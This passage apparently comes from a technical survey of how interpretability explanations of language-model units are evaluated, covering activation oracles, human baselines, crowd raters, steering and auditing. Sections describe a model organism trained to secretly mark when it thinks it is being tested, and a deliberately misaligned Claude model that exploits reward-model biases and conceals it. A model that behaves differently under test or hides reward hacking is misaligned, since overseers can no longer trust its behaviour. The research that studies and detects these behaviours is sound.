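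Bauer and colleagues filtered answers on the same task by agreement between samples. Without the filter, their oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The filter discards roughly three fifths of the correct answers, which may be acceptable if an auditor needs a few reliable leads.

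As with claims that recur in an NLA's descriptions, agreement offers little protection against the oracle's own mistaken beliefs. The secret-word task mostly avoids this problem because nothing would lead the oracle to associate a particular word with a particular copy. Good calibration on secret words therefore might not carry over to questions on which the oracle already has beliefs.

### Wrong answers and vague ones

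The secret-word task is one of eleven in AObench, which Bauer and colleagues use to score their oracles. Some tasks have planted answers. For others, the tester gets the answer from the target, for example by interrupting its reasoning and making it answer a multiple-choice question immediately. Answers obtained this way are more natural than a planted word, but an oracle may be able to predict them from the topic alone.

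AObench also scores oracles for hallucination and vagueness. The two scores need to be read together because an oracle that always answers "the model is considering the problem" will rarely be wrong but will be useless. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the original conversational training data, the oracle at first hallucinated more, which they attribute to its more specific claims. Their later changes raised its hallucination score (higher is better) from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its score for specific answers rose from 0.08 with the original training to 0.21, where 0 is chance, so the answers were still often vague.

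The hallucination score averages four tasks, which test for invented details but also include identifying the subject of a problem, noticing that information is missing, and predicting the numbers in a sum. When an oracle gets a number wrong, it may have invented the number, or the activation may not have contained it. Language models judge some of the answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that these judges are noisy and that several measures depend on how the prompt is worded. They couldn't get a judge to separate good answers from bad ones reliably, even with detailed instructions, and they recommend reading a sample by hand.

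One AObench task gives the oracle activations taken from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. This helps rule out answers based only on those words, but the oracle could still be reconstructing the earlier context and reasoning from it. In an early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of the activations, and that model performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider that run strong evidence. A careful repeat would show how much of the AObench score requires activations.

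### A model that marks suspected tests

Auditors often want to know about a belief that changes from prompt to prompt, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. One such belief is whether the target thinks it is being tested, which could make it behave better than it would in ordinary use. The target's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to this belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older model. But the newer model mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

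To get a known answer for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it believed it was being tested. They trained it first on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models with this habit, then on examples of its own reasoning, edited to remove any discussion of tests or the sign. When the finished model is told that it belongs to the invented family, the sign should reveal a belief that doesn't appear in its reasoning.

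Statements about testing strongly affected how often the model added the sign. It added the sign to 5% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and to 94% when the system prompt included a statement that the model was being evaluated. With a statement that this was not an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset in that comparison.

Without such a statement, the sign seems to mean something narrower, closer to "this looks like an exam question". It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It was more common on prompts where the original Qwen model's output included a remark that the question looked like a test. But it was slightly less common where the output included a remark about the intentions behind the request, which is often the kind of suspicion that matters for safety.

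Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used linear probes, an Activation Oracle, and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into words using the average effect of the later layers. They built all of these from the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Across four datasets, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens, and 0.63 for the best oracle setting. Even these figures are probably optimistic, because each comes from the best of many versions the researchers tried.

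In one dataset, the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", was enough on its own to predict the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A probe that did well on this dataset could have been detecting that word instead of any belief about testing.

The methods could have scored low without missing a belief that was present. The model may have decided that it was being tested only after the activation was recorded, or the sign may have been an imperfect record of what it believed. A probe trained to predict the sign would show whether the activations contained enough information to score higher.

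A high score would not have shown that the oracle was reading Qwen's own judgment of whether the prompt was a test, because the oracle, a copy of Qwen, could have reconstructed the prompt and judged for itself. Before oracle training, Qwen already reached an AUC of 0.58 on the same task in its best setting, and the training improved this only slightly.

Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because their model relies on obvious cues and openly marks its belief that it is being tested. If they are right, the methods would probably do worse on a natural model that hides a subtler suspicion. But the training that taught the model to mark its belief may also have changed how it represents being tested. That would put methods built on the original Qwen at a disadvantage they wouldn't have with an unaltered model.

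## Human explainers, scorers and raters

A unit in an ordinary model wasn't built to have a known explanation, so researchers usually compare the language model with a person. The person may act as explainer, scorer or rater, and each role tests a different assumption about what the language models know.

| What the person does | Compared with | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|
| Writes explanations from example texts | The explainer | The explainer has the concept and can spot it in the examples |
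| Predicts activations from an explanation | The scorer | The scorer can apply the explanation as well as a human reader |
| Rates explanations | The score | Explanations that score well also seem accurate to people |
| Grades the answers a model judge has graded | The judge | The judge can recognise a correct answer |

None of these comparisons helps if the person has the same gap in knowledge as the model.

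### Explanations written by people

In its 2023 study of GPT-2, OpenAI had contractors write and evaluate explanations, and concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones. That result is more than three years old, and newer models have long surpassed GPT-4. In later comparisons, people have not clearly outperformed models.

Atkinson and Feucht describe two of these comparisons. In the first, a method called SASC used GPT-3 to explain features of BERT, an older language model, and its explanations scored higher than human ones. The score measured how strongly a feature responded to new text written from the explanation. Such a score can favour narrow explanations, so a person who tried to cover all of a feature's behaviour might score lower than a model that described only the most common case. In the second, people received the same prompt and tools as MAIA, the agent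 that investigates vision models. On artificial neurons with known labels, human judges marginally preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

The most detailed human baseline comes from Choi and colleagues. Four experts each described a few neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The one who scored consistently higher, also one of the researchers, then described 100 random neurons. This annotator used the same excerpts as the automated explainer and never saw its descriptions. The work took six hours, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron.

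On held-out test excerpts, the human descriptions scored 0.55 on average and the automated ones 0.61. The automated description scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. With the untrained simulator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the human descriptions averaged 0.34 and the automated ones 0.38, and the automated description scored higher on 65 neurons.

The automated system had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the annotator had three on average. If the scores of one writer's attempts at the same neuron had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 25 would score about 0.06 higher than the best of three, which would account for the whole gap between the system and the annotator. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of extra attempts, because the annotator revised earlier attempts instead of making independent ones.

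The annotator could also test each draft on the fine-tuned simulator and revise it to raise the score. The score of 0.55 therefore measures how well one expert could write for that simulator. An explanation written for another person might differ, particularly if the simulator lacked a concept that the annotator had.

EleutherAI ran a smaller comparison while developing its detection and fuzzing tests. Gonçalo Paulo explained 35 features of an SAE for GPT-2, while the language models explained 350. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average score is uncertain by about ±0.05 for Paulo and ±0.016 for a model. The comparison can therefore reveal a large gap between them but not a difference of a few hundredths. Comparing both on the same 35 features would remove some of this noise.

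A sample of 35 is also too small to study gaps in knowledge. If an explainer lacks the concept for 2% of features, there is a 49% chance that the sample includes none of them. Even with more features, one person's results can't show how much people differ. Paulo was also helping to design the tests, which could have helped him write explanations that suited them. However, EleutherAI cautions that people do not always write to maximise these scores.

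### People as scorers and judges

OpenAI also compared its simulators with people. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger models made better simulators, but none reached human performance. This makes it more likely that the simulator's errors caused some of the low scores in the 2023 study.

Few researchers have repeated this comparison, probably because scoring takes a long time. Paulo and colleagues used a detection test with 200 passages per feature. At 32 tokens each, the passages total roughly 4,800 words, or 20 minutes of reading. A person would need nearly 120 hours to score 350 features once.

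Rating an explanation is quicker. OpenAI's human evaluators preferred higher-scoring explanations, which is some evidence against hidden codes shared only by the explainer and simulator. Lee and colleagues later had five people from their own group rate explanations from the five prompts they were comparing, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The raters rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and chose the best, making 240 evaluations per explainer model.

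With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, human ratings and simulation scores ranked the same prompts first, second and last. OpenAI's original prompt came last, with an average rating of 3.49, while the best prompt averaged 4.31. With GPT-4, all five prompts averaged between 4.27 and 4.40, and no prompt was significantly better than the others. Human ratings therefore matched simulation scores when explanations differed considerably, but they provide less evidence about small differences.

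Raters scored explanations highly even when the explanations predicted activations poorly. They gave GPT-4's explanations more than 4 out of 5, but for the same kind of neurons, the activations simulated from its explanations had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the real ones. The simulator, GPT-3.5, may have applied the explanations badly. But the raters could also see the neuron's activations while reading the explanation, and recognising that "family members" fits a set of marked words is easier than predicting which words a neuron will respond to. These ratings therefore mainly measure plausibility.

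Model judges need checking too, particularly since Bauer and colleagues found theirs noisy. Li, Guo and colleagues' judge, for example, agreed with people 81.25% of the time in their study of models that explain themselves. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers get the same grade. If a judge and a person each accept 80% of answers, they will agree on 68% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

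$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this hypothetical case, an observed agreement of 81.25% would give a kappa of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

### Finding the odd passage out

A person may recognise a pattern without being able to put it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test for such recognition without using an explanation. The evaluator sees five 32-token passages. Four activate a given feature at similar strengths, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The evaluator has to pick the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

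Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They picked the intruder 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time for passages with the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Several language models did the same task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.84, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for three other models and 0.64 for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models agreed slightly more with one another than with the human evaluators, at 0.85 to 0.91. This might mean they share habits that people don't have, but the human scores were also noisier, since they came from 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100.

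People mostly found the features more interpretable than the models did. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that the models were not succeeding by finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. The averages don't rule out such patterns for individual features. The human evaluators also had the advantage of remembering a feature from earlier questions, while the models answered each question without access to the earlier ones. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the questions to reduce this effect, but with up to 20 questions on a feature, some learning seems likely.

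The marks on the passages may also reveal which one is the intruder. They show where the feature fires in the four activating passages, but fall on random tokens in the intruder. If the feature usually fires on short phrases, an evaluator could pick the passage with scattered marks without reading the text. A tester could avoid this by marking the words in the intruder where a different feature fires.

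Leaving out the explanation removes any problem with its wording, but random intruders are as easy to reject as random negatives in detection. If 2% of possible intruders are medical, someone with no knowledge of pharmacology can find the drug unit's intruder about 98% of the time. If all the intruders were medical, that person would have to guess.

EleutherAI saw a similar effect in its detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance when it chose non-activating passages that activated other features with similar directions. Some of those passages may also have activated the original feature, so the explanations were probably slightly better than this result suggests.

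### Raters hired online

Crowdsourcing sites offer many more raters, but those raters make more mistakes. Lee and colleagues decided against using one because they thought judging explanations required too much attention and expertise. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to make crowd ratings more reliable, using raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to evaluate explanations of neurons in two image-recognition models.

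Earlier crowd studies usually showed raters the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked how well the explanation fitted them. This measures only recall, so it misses explanations that are too broad, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out in the first version of their study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They instead showed raters an explanation with 15 images and asked them to select every image that contained the concept. They then calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations over the whole range of images.

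Doing this for every image in a set of 50,000 would cost about $600 per explanation. To reduce the cost, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find images likely to affect the correlation. Raters saw more of those images, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for the uneven sample.

The study measured the raters' errors on ten neurons whose correct concept was a category in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. Nine people judged each image, and about 23% of their answers disagreed with the ImageNet labels. Some of those labels are wrong or ambiguous, so the true error rate may be lower. The first version of the study reported a rate of 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the concepts chosen.

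Errors at this rate would ruin the score for a rare concept. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, and three people judge each image, each independently wrong 23% of the time. A majority vote would correctly identify about 43 of the 50 images, but would also wrongly label about 6,700 others as containing the concept.

The correction uses Bayes' rule. If $\beta$ is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has judged it, and $\eta$ is the raters' error rate, then after $y$ "yes" answers and $n$ "no" answers the odds that it contains the concept are

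$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, the probability that the concept is present is only 15% after two "yes" answers and one "no", although a majority vote would count it as present. After three "yes" answers, the probability is 66%.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. This may be reasonable for mistakes caused by lapses of attention, which are likely in a task that takes about a second per image, but not for those caused by a lack of knowledge. Three people who can't tell two species of warbler apart may all select the wrong bird, and the formula will count their shared mistake as strong evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't improve the raters' knowledge of a subject, that their study may favour simple descriptions, and that specialised concepts may require expert raters.

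The full study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 180 images and three raters per image, and cost $2,160. The best explanation method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Oikarinen and colleagues found that explanations from language-model systems, including MAIA, did no better than simpler methods, partly because they were too specific to the strongest activations. These results are less favourable to MAIA than the comparison on artificial neurons, where people slightly preferred its explanations to human ones.

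The figure of 0.2 comes from human ratings adjusted with SigLIP, a model that supplied the starting probability $\beta$ for each image. The winning method, Linear Explanations, had also used SigLIP to learn its explanations. With the same starting probability for every image, the winner's average correlation across the two models was 0.11 instead of 0.21, and its lead over the next method shrank from 0.07 to 0.02. It still came first, so the ranking seems fairly sound, but some of its lead may come from knowledge it shares with SigLIP.

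### Experts and curated databases

Protein models are useful for finding gaps in knowledge because few people can judge a claim about a binding site. These models are trained on amino acid sequences, much as language models are trained on sequences of words. Researchers can compare the models' features with Swiss-Prot, a database where specialists have recorded what is known about individual proteins.

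*InterPLM* (2024) compared SAE features from a protein model with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, including binding sites and structural patterns. As a control, the researchers repeated the comparison on models with randomised weights. None of the features in those models matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. This resembles Heap and colleagues' finding that random language models have many features that fire on a single word. With the database, the researchers could tell these simple features from biologically meaningful ones without using a language model to judge them.

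*RumiFold* (2026) used a longer list of 562 concepts for individual positions in a protein and 8,714 for whole proteins, and checked features against the annotations of 100,000 proteins. In one model, 13.7% of features met the standard for a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained SAE.

The other 86.3% may still be meaningful, because a missing annotation counts against a feature. Suppose a feature fires on 100 proteins that all have a certain binding site, but Swiss-Prot records the site for only 60 of them. Its measured precision would be 0.60 instead of the true 1.00. *RumiFold* therefore treats its figures as lower bounds. *InterPLM* identified one cluster of features with no Swiss-Prot label as responding to glycosyltransferases, a class of enzymes.

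A language model is much more likely to supply a label. A group of GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of an SAE for ESMC, another protein model. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports 2,984 features labelled as ligand-binding sites, 3,096 as structural motifs and 1,189 as catalytic functions, among other categories. These counts don't measure how often the labels were right. The 13.7% figure isn't an error rate for these labels either, because it comes from a different model and measures whether features match a fixed list of concepts.

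To estimate the error rate, a tester could draw 200 of the labels at random and have protein scientists check each one against proteins that GPT-5 had not seen when writing it. If 40 labels were wrong, the error rate would be about 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points. Some of the proteins should be close relatives that do not activate the feature, because otherwise a label as broad as "enzyme" would pass too easily. The scientists should also judge some labels taken from other features, without being told which. If they accept many of these swapped labels, their approval of the real ones is weak evidence that those are correct.

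The database and the scientists would make up for each other's weaknesses. A scientist may recognise a concept that nobody has recorded, which Swiss-Prot can't confirm. But a fluent description might persuade a scientist, whereas it wouldn't affect a comparison with recorded annotations.

### What a human baseline should report

Paulo and Belrose and Oikarinen and colleagues all call human evaluation the gold standard. That seems right for features that represent familiar concepts, because an explanation is of little value to people who can't use it. Human judgment is a weaker standard where people lack the concept. Expertise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Experts also wrote the published labels for circuits, and some of those appear to be wrong. A unit may even represent something that no human has a word for. A person's failure to explain such a unit would not show that the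 unit is meaningless or that the model's explanation is wrong.

Human evaluators also disagree with each other. In a smaller comparison on 40 features, Paulo and Belrose found that two people's intruder scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so Claude would have looked considerably less reliable in a study that used only the second person. All three figures are rough because each person answered only three to five questions per feature, but the difference between the two people is a good reason to publish the agreement between people alongside the agreement between people and models.

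The precision of a human baseline depends on the number of people as well as the number of features. If people's average scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.05, a baseline from one person is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, even with a thousand features. With five people, the uncertainty falls to about 0.04. Choi and colleagues' gap of 0.06 between human and automated descriptions is good evidence about their annotator, but it doesn't show that other experts would also have scored lower. Researchers should also report how they chose the people, because the best of four volunteers is a higher standard than the average one.

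People and models should work on the same units from the same evidence. This is usually practical for writing explanations. The forty passages that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer total roughly 950 words, which a person can read in about four minutes. If the model gets several attempts or can check its score between them, the person should be able to do the same. If the person can look up an unfamiliar term, the model should be able to as well, or the report should at least mention the difference.

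Studies should specify their annotators' field of expertise, because "expert annotator" here often means an expert in interpretability. For the drug unit, a tester could recruit five pharmacologists and five interpretability researchers and give everyone the same passages as the model. If the pharmacologists name the interaction but the researchers and the model write "medical text", the passages contain enough information to identify the interaction, and the model probably lacked the relevant knowledge. The tester could check this by giving the model short descriptions of this interaction and several others, then asking it to explain the unit again. If nobody names the interaction, the passages may be uninformative or the whole group may lack the concept, and adding more people with the same training would not show which.

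## Changing the model and predicting its behaviour

Even if pharmacologists correctly name the drug interaction from the passages on which the unit fires, the target model might not use the unit. Its value may have no effect on later layers, or other units may carry the same information. Held-out scores can't show whether the model uses the unit, so testers change the unit's value and check the output.

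If the model uses the unit to recognise the interaction, setting it to zero should make the model less likely to warn a patient who takes both drugs but shouldn't affect its advice about broken wrists. The explanation "medical text" implies a broader effect. A tester who knows no pharmacology could zero the unit on several thousand medical passages and read the ones where the model's next-word probabilities change most.

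Ablation means setting a unit to zero, and steering means adding the unit's direction to the activation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary for a behaviour on the texts tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. Steering may also bypass whatever normally activates the feature.

The output can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a tester who edits a feature and puts the SAE's version back into the model also deletes everything the SAE failed to capture. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that keeping this leftover part isolates the edit. The controls it lists include edits that change nothing, other edits of the same size, and measurements of behaviour that should stay the same.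 Even a well-controlled effect shows only what the manipulation does, and according to the survey, using it to explain the unmodified model requires further evidence.

The size of the effect matters too. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) changed single SAE features in models answering multiple-choice questions. When the model's original answer was wrong, changing a selected feature corrected it 0.189% of the time, 0.132 percentage points more often than changing a random active feature (95% interval 0.024 to 0.257). That difference is probably real, but it seems too small to justify calling any of these features the reason for the model's answers.

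### GPT-4's most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons against the neurons' activations and by intervention. For the first test, they randomly selected 300 neurons from the about 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. These were GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations.

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the explanation was correct, the neuron should have fired on every sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the explanation. They checked the GPT-3.5 sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

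On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations (precision), and the explanations fitted 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (recall). The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations taken from other neurons. GPT-4's explanations therefore captured something about these neurons, but errors this frequent would matter to anyone relying on the explanations.

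GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and often failed to fire on days without "on" before them. Another neuron, which GPT-4 explained as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "drastic" and "major". GPT-4 presumably had all the concepts it needed, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these mistakes.

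The recall figure is somewhat harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only to describe the strongest activations. The same threshold makes the precision figure lenient, because a neuron counts as firing more easily, but the neurons still did not fire on about a third of the strings that should have activated them.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and wrote two tasks for each one. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", for example. As in the example with the year after 2000, they gave chosen neurons their values from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match that prompt. The share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy:

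$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\tau(M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b))=\tau(M(s))\bigr]$$

Here $b$ is the prompt being processed, $s$ is the prompt that supplies the new values, $a(s)$ are the neurons' values on $s$, and $\tau$ extracts the model's answer. $P$ is a set of 256 prompt pairs, all built from inputs that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

Swapping one neuron never changed the answer in this way, so Huang and colleagues swapped groups, from 1% of the neurons under test up to all of them, starting with those that GPT-4's explanations tied most confidently to the concept. On every task except numbers, these groups had about as much effect as random groups of the same size. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of it.

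The comparison with correlated neurons matters because, if no group had changed the answers, the tasks might have been unsuitable or the information might have been somewhere else. Since other neurons in the same layers did change the answers, GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which ones mattered. But the result is weaker evidence about any single explanation. A neuron might represent locations and have no visible effect on its own because a hundred others also represent them. Huang and colleagues recognise that failure on two tasks doesn't rule out a role in a third.

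### Describing a unit by its effects

OpenAI's explainer had no information about how the neurons affected the output, so it unsurprisingly described those effects badly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the explainer this information in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their features fires on competitive business text and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. A good description needs both facts, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

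Their cheapest method, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ as though it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. A second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

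To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified the feature it described, then repeated this with two random features. A language model read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions written from example texts passed 49.2% of the time, those from the VocabProj method 56.5%, and those from the TokenChange method 54.9%.

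The ranking reversed on the test of which inputs activate a unit. On neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary descriptions passed 85.6% of the time and Choi and colleagues' best-of-many descriptions passed 89.8%, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the output-based methods. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests. For Gemma, combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points.

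These results are good evidence that the usual descriptions leave out what a unit does, but weaker evidence that the new descriptions get it right. VocabProj gives the explainer a list of words that the feature promotes, and the test then checks whether the description matches text full of promoted words, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. The alternatives also come from random features, so "medical text" would pass easily for the drug unit unless the other two features happened to be medical too.

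### Editing the explanation

The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can turn a changed description into a changed activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break in a couplet it was writing. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude normally finished the second with "rabbit". The description already mentioned rabbits, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

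They rewrote the description $z$ to get an edited version $z'$, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the line break:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z')-\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$$

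$\alpha$ sets the strength. At values of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at about 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A rate of 50% is strong evidence that the added vector affects the ending, because a line of verse can end in many ways and Claude usually chose "rabbit". It doesn't mean that the description was half right. The failures could have several causes, including an inaccurate reconstruction or a plan spread over several tokens. The layer also seems to matter. Replacing the whole activation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, for which the researchers could use the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

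The successes can also be explained in more than one way. The edit put both "mouse" and "house" into the description, so the vector may just have made those words more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the steered lines don't look like the result of a new plan for a rhyme. Changing "rabbit" to another word that rhymes with "grab it" would be a better test, particularly if Claude then wrote a sensible line leading up to it.

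The test also covers only the words that changed between the two versions of the description. Both versions quoted a line about a white jacket that was nowhere in the prompt. Most of the effect of this false claim cancels when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other, so the rhyme could change every time even though the claim is false.

The verbalizer's description may even have been unnecessary. Someone could write "a poem about a rabbit" and "a poem about a mouse" without looking at any activation, run both through the reconstructor, and steer with the difference between the two outputs. If that worked equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn words into useful directions, but not that the verbalizer had read a plan. *VERS* (2026), which edits NLA descriptions to make models reason more briefly, acknowledges that it did not test such generic hand-written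 texts.

In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the answer. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula. Steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and the model always gave a number.

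This is better evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. However, Claude always gives an odd number when the formula is absent, so making the information about the reward less clear might have had the same effect as reversing it. A prompt that rewards odd numbers would be a useful check, because a belief that odd numbers are penalised should push Claude towards even ones. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

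### An audit with a planted motive

People want explanations to help them find out why a model behaves as it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations for this purpose on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training text included invented documents about a University of Oxford paper on 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give such recipes higher scores.

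The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced this target. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the odd behaviours.

Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the activations across the response, and found one that mentioned known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea connecting them.

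NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They gave no benefit when agents could search only the earlier training text, because those agents found the Oxford documents almost at once. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their own on 22 of the reports. They had added a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the older rubric favoured evidence from training data. That seems fair, but it means part of the rubric was written with this kind of tool in mind.

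It is harder to tell where the information in the descriptions came from. The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained information about the Oxford study. The verbalizer sometimes named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" It might have read the name from the activation or recalled it from training. An auditor looking for the motive could use the clue either way, since the verbalizer learned about the study from the same training as the target. But only a clue read from the activation would show that the target was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

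There is some evidence that the verbalizer reads the activations. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general, although it began as a copy of the same model, which would be surprising if the verbalizer were just reciting what it knew. A cleaner control would feed activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer and count how often its explanations still mentioned the study.

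The researchers used the earlier layer rather than the later one because previous work on this target had found the relevant feature there. An auditor with a new model would not know which layer to choose, and the wrong choice might remove most of the advantage. Longer training may not help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that performance on their own auditing tests improved early in training, but that further training could make some of it worse.

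### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

A planted motive provides an answer key, but natural behaviour doesn't come with one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, get around this by asking a narrower question whose answer they can measure: if someone edited the prompt in a particular way, would the behaviour change? Their system is called CHIVE. (This is a different paper from the one that introduced Activation Oracles, though Karvonen led both.)

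CHIVE runs a target model on real user prompts, 30 times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour. In one case Gemma-3-27B explained a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating agent then edited the prompt in various ways and ran the target again. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model.

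The researchers turn each such experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

A predictor then reads the original prompt and response and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also make five calls to an Activation Oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It may read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The table gives three predictors' AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

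| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
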